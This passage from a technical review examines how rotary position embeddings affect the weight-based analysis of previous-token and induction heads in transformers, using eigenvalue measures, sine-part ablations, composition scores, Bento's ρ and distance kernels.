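| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 96 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, 25% | 64 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, 25% | 128 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, 100% | 128 | 0.79 |

The first four models are at 0.26 or below, and the last three are at 0.79 or above. Li describes the two groups as being in the bottom quartile and the top fifth, which is slightly too strong because BLOOM's 0.26 and Llama's 0.79 fall just outside those ranges. The separation holds for the top one, three or ten heads, and when Li leaves out any one model. Head dimension doesn't explain it, because models with the same dimension appear in both groups.

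Seven models provide only limited evidence, however. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so the probability of a perfect separation in the predicted direction by chance is 1 in 35, or 0.029. This is the strongest result the test could give with seven models. The two Pythia models also share a design, and counting them as one would raise the probability to 1 in 15. Only one of the seven models uses ALiBi.

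Correlations across all of a model's heads do not show this pattern. D and the previous-token score are positively correlated in all seven models, and the correlation is slightly higher in GPT-Neo (0.41) than in Llama (0.38), even though the two models' strongest previous-token heads have opposite profiles. Most heads attend little to the previous token, and differences among those heads largely determine the correlation.

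Previous-token heads rank high in the rotary models because training lowered D in most other heads, to a median between 0.40 and 0.45. Their own D is about 0.61, the same as the random baseline, so their imaginary eigenvalues aren't unusually large in absolute terms. In Pythia-1.4B, even the previous-token heads are typically 3.7 standard deviations below the baseline, but the median head is 13.9 below it. A high rank isn't enough to find these heads. In Llama, their median rank is 0.79, which means about 215 of the model's 1,024 heads have a higher D than a typical previous-token head.

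### Why the position scheme could make this difference

A model with learned position vectors adds them to the residual stream at the start, so a head can find the previous token by matching its own position vector to the adjacent one. A symmetric W_QK can do this because, although it gives both neighbours the same score, the causal mask removes the later one. Li therefore expects these heads to have mostly real eigenvalues, like heads that match content.

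*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that Pythia has no such position vectors. A rotary head can instead attend more strongly to the previous token by turning its queries relative to its keys. Li argues that this turning produces the complex eigenvalues.

Wendler's hand-built previous-token head, in which W_Q = αR(−1)W_K, shows when this argument works. If the rows of W_K are orthonormal, each frequency block gives M(0) the eigenvalue pair αe^(iθ) and αe^(−iθ), so D is the average of |sin θ| over the blocks. D would be 0.84 for a head that used only the fastest block, but 0.11 for a head with dimension 128 and base 10,000 that weighted every block equally. High values of D therefore fit heads that rely on fast blocks, such as the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues studied in Gemma 7B.

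In Wendler's own version, however, every token maps to the same key, and M(0) is a positive multiple of uuᵀ, where u is the constant direction in the stream. This matrix is symmetric, so D is zero. The M(0) of a rotary previous-token head can therefore have complex eigenvalues, but it doesn't have to.

ALiBi is the most useful comparison because it keeps position out of W_QK. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) defines ALiBi's penalty as the distance multiplied by a fixed slope for each head. In a model with eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256. Li infers that W_QK needs no positional structure under this scheme, and BLOOM's low rank is consistent with that.

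The penalty alone doesn't make a previous-token head, though. It is zero for the attending token itself, so W_QK still has to give a token a low score with itself. Only the symmetric part affects that score, so negative real eigenvalues would be enough. This would also fit BLOOM's low rank, but Li doesn't examine how BLOOM's heads keep this score low.

### What M(0) leaves out

Reversing the offset changes the sign of every sine and leaves every cosine alone. In a rotary head, the difference between looking back Δ tokens and looking forward Δ tokens is therefore

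M(Δ) − M(−Δ) = 2 Σ sin(Δθ)(aeᵀ − bcᵀ),

which contains only the sine parts. M(0), the sum of the cosine parts, has no information about this difference beyond what the two kinds of part happen to share.

Take again the single block with θ = 1, the query (0.54, −0.84) and the key (1, 0), whose score peaks at the previous token:

| Offset | −1 (next token) | 0 | 1 (previous token) | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
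| Cosine contribution | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Sine contribution | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Score | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |

The cosine contribution is symmetric around offset zero, where it is highest. The sine contribution moves the peak to offset 1, the previous token. A causal model never uses offset −1, so in practice the sine contribution matters because it raises the score at offset 1 above the score at offset 0.

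Li measures a head's sine share, the squared size of its sine parts divided by the total squared size of its sine and cosine parts. A random head has a share of one half. In the three rotary models, the correlation between sine share and previous-token score ranges from 0.42 to 0.53. In Llama, heads with high previous-token scores also tend to have their sine parts in fast blocks.

The sine parts and M(0) are made up of the same rows a, b, c and e, so D and the sine share could reflect the same structure. To check this, Li calculated the correlation between D and the previous-token score, controlling first for ‖T‖/‖M‖ and then also for the sine share and the frequencies of the sine parts. The added controls reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.14 in Pythia-410m, from 0.50 to 0.31 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.33 to 0.006 in Llama. The reductions were smaller when the calculation used only ranks,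 at 10 per cent for Pythia-1.4B and 70 per cent for Llama.

Much of the effect in the Pythia models doesn't depend on how the coordinates pair up. As a control, Li shuffled the coordinates, which leaves M(0) and D unchanged, and the sine parts from the shuffled pairs still removed an average of 31 to 38 per cent of the correlation. The true pairs removed 61 per cent in Pythia-410m, more than nearly all of the 50 shuffles, but only 38 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, which wasn't clearly better than chance (p = 0.12). In these models, a large part of the link between D and the sine parts may come from which quarter of the coordinates rotates. When Li invented pairs for the models with learned positions, the sine shares showed no relation to previous-token attention.

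### Removing the sine parts from a head

These are all correlations between quantities that come from the same weights. Li also tested the sine parts directly by setting them to zero in one head at a time, for every head in the three rotary models. The head then uses Σ cos(Δθ)(acᵀ + beᵀ) at offset Δ. This leaves M(0) unchanged, so any loss of function comes from something M(0) doesn't contain.

The test text was a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. Predicting the second copy is a task for induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them. In each model, one head stood out:

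| Model | Head's rank for previous-token score | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 1st of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1st of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2nd of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

If the position of the most important head were unrelated to previous-token attention, the probability of three such high ranks would be about 10⁻⁸. Without the sine parts, the average score in Pythia-410m's head no longer had a clear peak at the previous token.

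The ablation raised the losses by factors of two to four, but they stayed well below the loss from guessing, which would be above 10 if the random tokens came from the full vocabulary. The models could evidently still use much of the repetition, although the abstract describes the ablation as eliminating induction.

Other heads with high previous-token scores showed almost no effect, which Li attributes to several heads doing the same job. Between 92 and 99 per cent of all heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. Li considers Llama's top-ranked head too early to feed induction because it is in the first layer. That can't be a general rule, since the previous-token head in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model was also in the first layer. Li reports no matching experiment that removes the cosine parts from the same heads, so the results show that these heads depend on their sine parts, but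 not that they depend on them more than on the rest of their weights.

GPT-2 has no sine parts, so Li removed the antisymmetric part of its W_QK instead. In head 4.11, GPT-2's best-known previous-token head, this raised the loss on repeated sequences by about half. This head ranks at only 0.22 for D, so a head that ranks low for D can still need its antisymmetric part. Across all 144 heads, neither D nor ‖T‖/‖M‖ predicted which ones needed it.

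Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tried a broader range of measures, some computed from the weights and some from the attention patterns, on GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. None predicted how much damage removing a head would cause. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it connects to other heads, which no measure of one matrix captures.

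### When the pattern appears during training

If the sine share identifies previous-token heads in a trained model, it might also identify them during training, before they start attending to the previous token. Li tested this on 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, tracking the head that became each model's main previous-token head.

At the start of training, every head was at the random baseline, with D around 0.61 and a sine share of 0.500. The previous-token head then formed quickly, as these figures for the two models show:

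| Training step | Previous-token score | Rank of sine share within the model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.37 | 0.03–0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.99 |

At step 512, the head already gave more than a third of its attention to the previous token, but its sine share was among the lowest in the model, so ranking heads by sine share at that step would not have identified it as the future previous-token head. The head's sine-share rank and its attention to the previous token both jumped between the same two checkpoints, so the data can't show which changed first.

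Most of the contrast between this head and the others developed after about 4 billion tokens of training. From then until training ended at 300 billion tokens, the median D fell to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept their values of D. The main head's sine share rose slowly to 0.578. In the companion paper, Li found that the attention patterns of Pythia-410m also changed during training. Repeatedly applying a typical head's pattern came to amplify differences between positions less than a random pattern would. This change and the fall in D were both half complete at the 8.4-billion-token checkpoint.

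*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports a different order for another spectral measure. In three models with about a billion parameters each, that measure was already raised when heads formed, or earlier. The paper also identified heads anew at each checkpoint instead of tracing the final ones back through training. The induction heads present when the circuit formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Li's method would miss any previous-token head that formed early and later lost its role.

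### Training small models under constraints

Removing part of a trained head shows what that head depends on, but a model trained without that part might have found another solution. Li trained two-layer models with four heads per layer on a task that forces them to use induction. Each sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and the next token obeyed the rule 90 per cent of the time. Some models trained freely. Others paid a penalty for an antisymmetric part in W_QK or, if they were rotary, for having sine parts. Each version had five runs:

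| Positions | Constraint | Time to form the circuit, relative to the free model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Symmetric W_QK | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | Symmetric M(0) | 1.7 times |
| Rotary | No sine parts | 1.4 times |

The free models took 600 steps with learned positions and 940 with rotation. Every constraint caused a significant delay, but all the models eventually performed as well as the task allowed and had strong previous-token and induction heads.

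The rotary models with a symmetric M(0) still attended by direction. In their previous-token heads, T was only about 0.5 per cent of the size of M(0), but the sine share was 0.52, and the head's score varied with distance just as in the free models. A penalty on the antisymmetric part of M(0) acts only on the cosine parts, so the models could still use the sine parts. Wendler's hand-built head works in the same way, with a symmetric M(0) and a peak at the previous token. Neither D nor ‖T‖/‖M‖ can therefore rule out a directional preference in a rotary head. Bento's measure, which averages the squared size of M(Δ) − M(0) over offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, does include the sine parts, but Bento tested it on induction heads.

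Without sine parts, the rotary models' previous-token heads re-formed with a sine share of 0.005 and still gave the highest score to the previous token. Li had predicted that these models would have much more trouble. A score made only of cosines is the same at offsets 1 and −1, but it can peak at both, and the causal mask hides the peak at −1. Two blocks are enough to produce such a peak among nearby tokens. If one contributes cos(0.56Δ) and the other −0.4 cos Δ, the total is 0.60 at offset 0, 0.63 at offset 1 and 0.60 at offset 2. Other blocks would have to keep the score low further back, and large weights would have to widen the gap between offset 1 and its neighbors.

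The results for learned positions complicate Li's account of the seven large models. In the experiment, the symmetry constraint hurt the models most, because the solution the free models found fastest was antisymmetric. Yet the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo have low D. Li notes that these models trained on about 1,000 times as much data as those in the experiment, which may have given them time to find a harder solution. Testing this would require checkpoints from a large model with learned positions, but Li followed only the Pythia models through training.

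Li's companion paper repeats the ban on sine parts at a larger scale, in models with Pythia-160M's design trained on 4 billion tokens of real text. In the two runs without the penalty, the main previous-token heads were both in the third layer and had sine shares of 0.52 to 0.54. In the two runs with the penalty, they were in the fourth and sixth layers and had sine shares of about 0.005. Later layers may make it easier to attend to the previous token with almost no sine part, since the residual stream of a rotary model comes to carry some positional information, but Li didn't test whether these heads use it. A search for previous-token heads based on large sine parts would have missed both of them.

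## Induction heads: what their weights show under rotation

Previous-token heads matter largely because induction heads use their output. An induction head matches the current token with a label that a previous-token head has written at an earlier position, then copies the token at that position. Rotation affects the matching, which depends on the query-key matrix, but not the copying, which depends only on W_OV. In a rotary model, the matching therefore has to be checked at each offset.

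### Copying

The matrix W_U turns the final stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The table W_U W_OV W_E shows how attending to any token changes the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of this table to test for copying. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. A random table would have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in a one-layer model 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive-leaning eigenvalues.

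They call this strong evidence of copying, but not proof. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, the table with rows (4, −2) and (3, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own score by 1.

The test, like any other method that reads only W_OV, works the same way in a rotary model at any distance. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) built a general method called MAPS on the same kind of table. They chose 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and collected token pairs for each. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the highest entries in the first token's part of the table, which means the top 10 or 25 for most relations and models. A head that scores at least 15 per cent counts as implementing the relation.

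Five of their six models use rotary embeddings: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Phi-2. The sixth is GPT-2 xl. To check the scores, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts and looked at which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measures was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals. They also switched off the heads with the highest scores. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 0.95. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models.

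MAPS can't tell an induction head from any other copying head, because it leaves out W_QK. One of the checks shows the effect of this omission. The correlation for "word to last letter" was 0.67 when Elhelo and Geva forced each head to attend only to the token in question, but it fell to 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt. Most other relations changed much less.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy word meanings. It scored heads on both kinds of copying in four rotary models by moving their activations from one prompt to another. The two scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, so few heads do both kinds of copying. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) summed the W_OV matrices of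 the strongest concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b. The resulting matrix extracts a word's meaning from a stream vector, and a matching sum over token induction heads extracts its spelling. Reading W_OV one head at a time is risky, however, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found value and output components spread over several heads.

A few newer designs do rotate the values. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) rotates each value by its own position and undoes the query's rotation on the output. The output-value matrix becomes W_O R(−Δ) W_V, which changes with offset just as M(Δ) does. A block with θ = 1 that copies perfectly at offset zero subtracts nearly the same amount three tokens back, so one would have to repeat the eigenvalue test at each offset. In models with 354 million parameters, RoVE lowered perplexity from 15.64 to 15.52 at the training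 length.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model with the same complication. The model compresses groups of tokens into entries that serve as both keys and values, so rotating the keys also rotates the values. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) explains that the model rotates the last 64 coordinates and applies a reverse rotation to the attention output, which leaves the values' contributions rotated by relative position.

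### Matching through an earlier head

Suppose a token occurs at position p and again at position m. The previous-token head has labelled position p + 1 with the token at p. The induction head at m attends to the position with this label, p + 1, so its offset is m − p − 1. In a passage that repeats every 50 tokens, the offset is 49.

For a model without rotation, Elhage and colleagues describe the match with the table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E. W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. With rotation, the table becomes

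W_Eᵀ M(Δ) W_OV W_E.

The composed table doesn't include the previous-token head's query-key matrix. That matrix determines where the label comes from, but once the label is in the stream, only the induction head's rotation affects the match. This makes the composed table easier to read at offset zero than the whole circuit. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier theories of induction circuits neglected rotation and used other position schemes, such as ALiBi. In the rotary models it examined, heads that attend a fixed small distance back depend on fast and medium-speed blocks. An induction head that has to work at any distance needs slow blocks.

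The following idealised case shows how much the table can change. Suppose the key that the induction head forms from a label equals the query it forms from the token itself, so that W_K W_OV W_E = W_Q W_E. When a token meets its own label, the score is

Σ over blocks of |q|² cos(Δθ),

where |q| is the length of the query in that block. At offset zero all the cosines are one, and every token matches its label as well as it can. Further back, the result depends on where the query's length lies. These are the scores relative to offset zero for a head of dimension 128 with base 10,000:

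| Offset | Length spread equally over 64 blocks | Length only in the 16 slowest blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

The two heads can have identical tables at offset zero, but at an offset of a thousand tokens, one still matches a repeated token and the other barely does.

Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive the eigenvalues of its matching and copying tables were. All the induction heads lay in the corner where both sets of eigenvalues were strongly positive. In a rotary model, changing the offset can move a head along the matching axis but not the copying axis.

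Rotation may also leave fewer ways to build an induction head. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues mention a second mechanism, but it relies on adding position vectors to the residual stream, which rotary models don't do.

### Composition scores at offset zero

Li checked the link between the two heads in a trained rotary model. The measure was the K-composition score, the size of the product M(0) W_OV relative to the sizes of its factors. Li calculated it for each induction head with every head in earlier layers and ranked the results:

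| Model | Previous-token head | Induction head | Rank of the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 8.6 | 1st of 128 |
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 10.9 | 1st of 160 |
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 11.14 | 1st of 176 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.11 | 5.1 | 1st of 60 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.11 | 5.5 | 1st of 60 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.11 | 6.9 | 1st of 72 |

In head names such as 5.2, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Head 5.2 is also the head where removing the sine parts most damaged Pythia-410m's predictions on repeated text.

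These ranks probably don't depend much on the offset. If the rows of the induction head's W_Q are orthonormal, M(Δ) W_OV and M(Δ) each keep the same size at every Δ, so the score doesn't change. With other weights the score can change, but only because W_Q stretches some head coordinates more than others.

The same property limits what we can infer from the composition score. In a single matching block with θ = 1, the composed table three tokens back is almost the negative of the table at offset zero. At that distance the head gives repeated tokens low scores, but the composition score is exactly the same. A high rank for head 5.2 is therefore good evidence that the induction heads read from it, but not that they match the right tokens at the distances where they attend.

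A high rank may not be specific to induction heads either. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that GPT-2's head 4.11 scores high with the keys of many later heads, though they used a different measure. Heads 4.11 and 5.2 might also rank first for heads that do no induction, but Li reports ranks only for induction heads.

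The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues compares the directions that an earlier head can write with the directions that a later head's keys can read. It ignores how strongly either head uses each direction. If the two subspaces share exactly five perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals 5. They designed it because the composition score gives most weight to directions with large singular values. They don't discuss another advantage it has in rotary models. The kernel is exactly the same at every offset, because rotation never changes which stream directions the keys read. A simpler score, the size of W_K W_O relative to its factors, is also the same at every offset, because rotation preserves the size of this product.

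They tested all the measures on heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification. The table shows how well each measure, applied to one head's output and another's keys, ranked those heads above the rest. A perfect ranking would score 1:

| Model | Position scheme | Composition score | W_K and W_O only | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
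| BLOOM-560M | ALiBi | 0.157 | 0.261 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | rotary | 0.275 | 0.379 | 0.369 |

Both alternatives beat the composition score in the rotary model, but they also beat it in the models without rotation, so the improvement doesn't show that rotation caused the composition score's weaker performance. They are still the safer choice for studying a rotary model because they don't require choosing an offset.

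Li also found that GPT-2's induction heads tend to have fairly symmetric query-key matrices. Across all the model's heads, the correlation between induction score and ‖T‖/‖M‖ was −0.50. Li had predicted the opposite and attributes the result to the induction head matching content that the previous-token head has already moved. This explanation also assumes that the previous-token head writes its labels in directions related to the original tokens. Otherwise, the induction head would have to pair two different sets of directions, and its matrix would not be symmetric. A symmetric matrix therefore suggests that the label looks much like the token it came from. Even so, removing the antisymmetric part from induction head 5.1 raised GPT-2's loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77.

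### Predicting induction heads from ρ

All of these checks start from heads that researchers have already identified by running the model. Bento tries to predict which heads perform induction from their weights alone. The prediction uses a number called ρ, which measures how far a head's query-key matrix moves away from M(0):

ρ = average of ‖M(Δ) − M(0)‖² / ‖M(0)‖² over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length.

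Each offset is twice the previous one because the rotation speeds of the blocks are also spaced by a constant ratio. The permitted changes of head coordinates and multiplying W_Q or W_K by a constant both leave ρ unchanged.

For a single block in which the rows of W_Q are orthonormal and so are those of W_K, M(0) has a squared size of 2. The difference M(Δ) − M(0) has a squared size of 4(1 − cos Δθ), so each term in the average is

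2(1 − cos Δθ).

The term is zero when the block hasn't turned, 2 after a quarter turn and 4 after a half turn. With a context of 4,096 tokens, there are 13 offsets to average:

| θ, radians per token | Term at offset 1 | At 16 | At 256 | At 4,096 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 3.92 | 2.08 | 0.39 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 3.67 | 3.99 | 1.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 3.16 | 0.57 |
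| 0.000115 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The last row is the slowest block in a head of dimension 128 with base 10,000. A full head of this kind with orthonormal rows has ρ of about 1.0, and random weights give nearly the same value.

Bento measured induction scores on repeated random sequences and compared them with ρ in four models:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
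|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Even the weakest of these bands is unlikely to be a coincidence, because ten heads chosen at random would all fall in the lowest 30 per cent only about six times in a million. The direction of the effect also matches Shi and colleagues' finding that heads with a strong retrieval tendency depend more on slow frequency blocks.

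This result gives some support to reading induction heads at offset zero. Each term in ρ is the squared relative error from using M(0) in place of M(Δ). If ρ is 0.02, the error is typically around 15 per cent of the size of M(0). If ρ is 1, the error is as large as M(0) itself. Because ρ is an average, it can be small even when the error at long range is large, as it is for the slowest block, where the error at 4,096 tokens is 47 per cent. Bento's table gives the heads' ranks but not their values of ρ. A head in the lowest 30 per cent moves less than most others in its model, but M(0) could still describe it poorly.

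### Is a low ρ necessary for induction?

Bento concludes that low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. It is plausible that low ρ isn't sufficient, because about 300 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads fall in the lowest 30 per cent by ρ, and a head can match content without copying it or using a previous-token head's output.

Necessity is a much stronger claim than correlation, since a single induction head with a high ρ would refute it. A correlation describes a tendency across all the heads in a model, most of which do little or no induction, and the bands cover only ten heads per model. Depth could also explain part of the tendency. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B uses its fast blocks mainly in the first and last layers, and an induction head can't be in the first layer if it needs an earlier head's output. Bento doesn't compare heads within the same layer, which would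 control for depth.

The claim is false for weights in general. An induction head that does its matching in slow blocks can be given large fast-block weights that read only stream directions in which no token ever has a component. The head's scores stay the same on every text, but its ρ rises to nearly 2, because ρ counts every direction of the stream equally, whether or not the model uses it. Training is unlikely to produce such weights.

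The algebra does imply a weaker requirement, which is that the blocks that carry the match must turn slowly compared with the distances at which the head works. In an experiment in *AdaRoPE* (2026), models learned to retrieve information from windows of 1, 32, 128 or 512 tokens. The model with the shortest window used a band of fast blocks, and the band moved towards slower blocks as the window grew. An induction head that specialised in nearby repetitions could therefore have a higher ρ than one that worked over thousands of tokens. Training models with a penalty on low ρ, much as Li penalised sine parts, would test directly whether induction heads need a low ρ to form.

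Another difficulty is that adding the same amount to all of a query's scores can change ρ, although it doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose every token has the same component along some direction in the residual stream, and a head uses a very slow block to multiply this constant by something in the query. The product is almost the same for every key, so it hardly affects attention, but it increases ‖M(0)‖. If the added part is perpendicular to the original matrix and has nine times its squared size, ρ falls to about a tenth of its former value. Bento acknowledges the problem and says weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training, should limit it, but doesn't measure how large such parts are in the four models.

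None of those models adds biases to its queries and keys. With biases b_Q and b_K, the score gains three terms, including b_Qᵀ R(−Δ) b_K, which depends on distance but not content. ρ as defined omits these terms, so it doesn't fully describe heads in Pythia, where Li measured the composition ranks. Appending a constant 1 to the stream vector, as Franco and Crovella did for circuit tracing, would include the biases in M(Δ).

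The reversed sign in Bento's formula does not change ρ in a block with orthonormal rows. In other blocks, the printed formula would measure the head at offsets a causal model never uses.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) proposes a score that estimates, for a real query and two real keys, how often the head's preference between the keys at distance zero reverses at other distances. Computing the score requires running the model, but it counts only the directions that the text uses. Adding the same amount to both keys doesn't change it. Applying the score to the labels that induction heads read could show whether a match seen in M(0) persists at longer distances.

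Bento also tried using ρ to extend a model's context. YaRN is a method for making a model handle longer texts than it saw in training. It slows the rotation of the slower blocks, so that their angles stay within the range that the model has met, and leaves the fastest blocks alone. Bento applied a fourfold extension to Mistral-7B, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest ρ:

| Heads changed | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
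|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| Half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Changing half the heads did less damage than changing all of them, but Bento reports no comparison with a random half or with the half that has the lowest ρ. Bento's two test lengths, 512 and 4,096 tokens, are within the range that Mistral already handles, where the method has nothing to improve. Bento attributes the high values at 4,096 tokens to being close to the context limit, but the unmodified model did better at that length than at 512, so length alone can't explain them. García-Castellanos and colleagues tested YaRN beyond the training length. For a rotary model trained on 1,024 tokens, YaRN lowered perplexity from 293.24 to 16.05 at 2,048 tokens and from 840.10 to 48.61 at 4,096.

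## Distance preferences computed from average queries and keys

Bento's ρ measures how much a head's query-key matrix changes with distance, but not which distances the head prefers. Bento describes it as a measure of capacity, since a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given text. The preference also depends on the queries and keys the text produces. Several researchers have therefore replaced a head's queries and keys with their averages, which reduces the head to a single curve of score against distance.

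### Why the weights don't fix a preference

Barbero and colleagues proved that for any nonzero query and any distance, some key makes the score highest at that distance. This key is the query rotated forward by that many steps. If W_K has full rank, some input vector produces this key, so the same weights can favour any distance, depending on what the residual stream contains.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) considers what position bias remains if all content vectors are zero. An ALiBi head still favours near tokens because of its fixed distance penalty, but a rotary head spreads its attention evenly because rotating a zero vector leaves it zero.

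Models with query and key biases are a partial exception, because the weights alone determine the bias term b_Qᵀ R(−Δ) b_K.

### The curve for one query and one key

For a fixed query and key, each frequency block adds |q| |k| cos(Δθ − φ) to the score, because rotation preserves the two lengths and reduces the angle φ from query to key by Δθ. Adding up the blocks gives the distance kernel:

s(Δ) = Σ over blocks of |q| |k| cos(Δθ − φ).

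In this example, a head has one fast block (θ = 1) and one slow block (θ = 0.01). The product of the query and key lengths is 4 in the fast block and 6 in the slow one. Keys A and B are both one radian ahead of the query in the fast block. In the slow block, key A points the same way as the query and key B points the opposite way.

| Offset | Fast block | Slow block, key A | Total, key A | Total, key B |
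|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 8.2 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | −4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.8 | −2.1 |
| 158 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 315 | 3.9 | −6.0 | −2.1 | 9.9 |

Key A scores highest at the previous token and key B about 315 tokens back, even though the weights are the same. The slow block determines which stretch of text scores highest, and the fast block determines which tokens within it do. The fast block nearly repeats every six tokens, so offset 7 scores almost as high as offset 1. The head would need blocks with other speeds to separate these two offsets.

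### What softmax no longer cancels

Suppose all of a head's keys share a component c. Without rotation, softmax would cancel its contribution, qᵀc, because it is the same for every key. With rotation, the contribution is qᵀR(−Δ)c, which depends on distance. In a block with θ = 1, let c be (2, 0). For the query (3, 0), the shared component adds 6.0, 3.2, −2.5 and −5.9 at offsets 0 to 3. For the query (0, 3), it adds 0, −5.0, −5.5 and −0.8. The shared component therefore creates a distance preference that varies with the query, even though it carries no information about any particular token.

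If the queries also share a component, part of this preference is the same for all of them. Write each query as the mean query m_Q plus a deviation, and each key as the mean key m_K plus a deviation. If the deviations of query and key are unrelated, they average out, and the average score at offset Δ is

m_Qᵀ R(−Δ) m_K.

This is the distance kernel of the average query and the average key. Averaging over tokens keeps the dependence on distance, whereas averaging over offsets removes it.

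*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) proves this formula for sequences of random tokens. The paper also reports on one-head models trained to copy the token one, two or three places back. The means accounted for 68 to 86 per cent of the squared length of the queries and keys, compared with a baseline of 1.6 per cent for vectors with no shared direction. When the target was two or three places back, the kernel computed from the means peaked at the correct offset.

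However, when the target was the previous token, the kernel peaked at offset 0, even though the head did attend to the target. At offset 0 the query and key come from the same token, so their deviations from the averages are related, and the formula leaves out a term. According to Singh and colleagues, this missing term is why the head attended so little to the current token.

*Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) uses a more general form that averages the products of query and key coordinates instead of multiplying their averages. In each block, the average of q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ multiplies the cosine, and the average of q₁k₂ − q₂k₁ multiplies the sine. This form remains exact when queries and keys are correlated, but it requires statistics on pairs of tokens, and those statistics can vary with the offset.

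In *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the term "intrinsic distance bias" for the distance preference that remains after averaging over content. They prove that this bias favours near tokens over far ones if a weighted average of the cosine coefficients is positive. The average was positive in a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 sampled pairs of positions. But with the paper's usual base of 500,000, the theorem as stated compares offsets 2 and 3 with offsets above 500,000, so it has little bearing on the distances in between, where most attention takes place.

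### Rotary offset features

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, computed these kernels for trained models. Jonasson averaged each block's unrotated queries and keys over all positions, then plotted each block's wave and the sum of all the waves. Blocks with longer mean vectors also had steadier angles, so the blocks with the least steady angles tend to contribute little to the sum.

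The main example is a head in Phi-1, a small model with 16 frequency blocks per head. The kernel is highest for the nearest few tokens and then falls quickly, like the head's actual attention. Block 12, counting from zero, has the longest mean vectors. It turns by 0.001 radians per token, so it completes less than a third of a turn over the model's context of 2,048 tokens.

Block 12 contributes about −35 to the score at distance zero. Within the first 50 tokens its contribution is almost constant, so softmax cancels it. Further back, it becomes more negative, which lowers the scores of distant tokens where the contributions of the faster blocks peak again. Without block 12, the head would attend to some of those tokens.

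Jonasson calls a block a rotary offset feature if its mean contribution is lower at every other distance in the context than at distance zero. Two conditions follow. If the context has length L, the block must not complete a turn within it, because its contribution would then return to the starting value:

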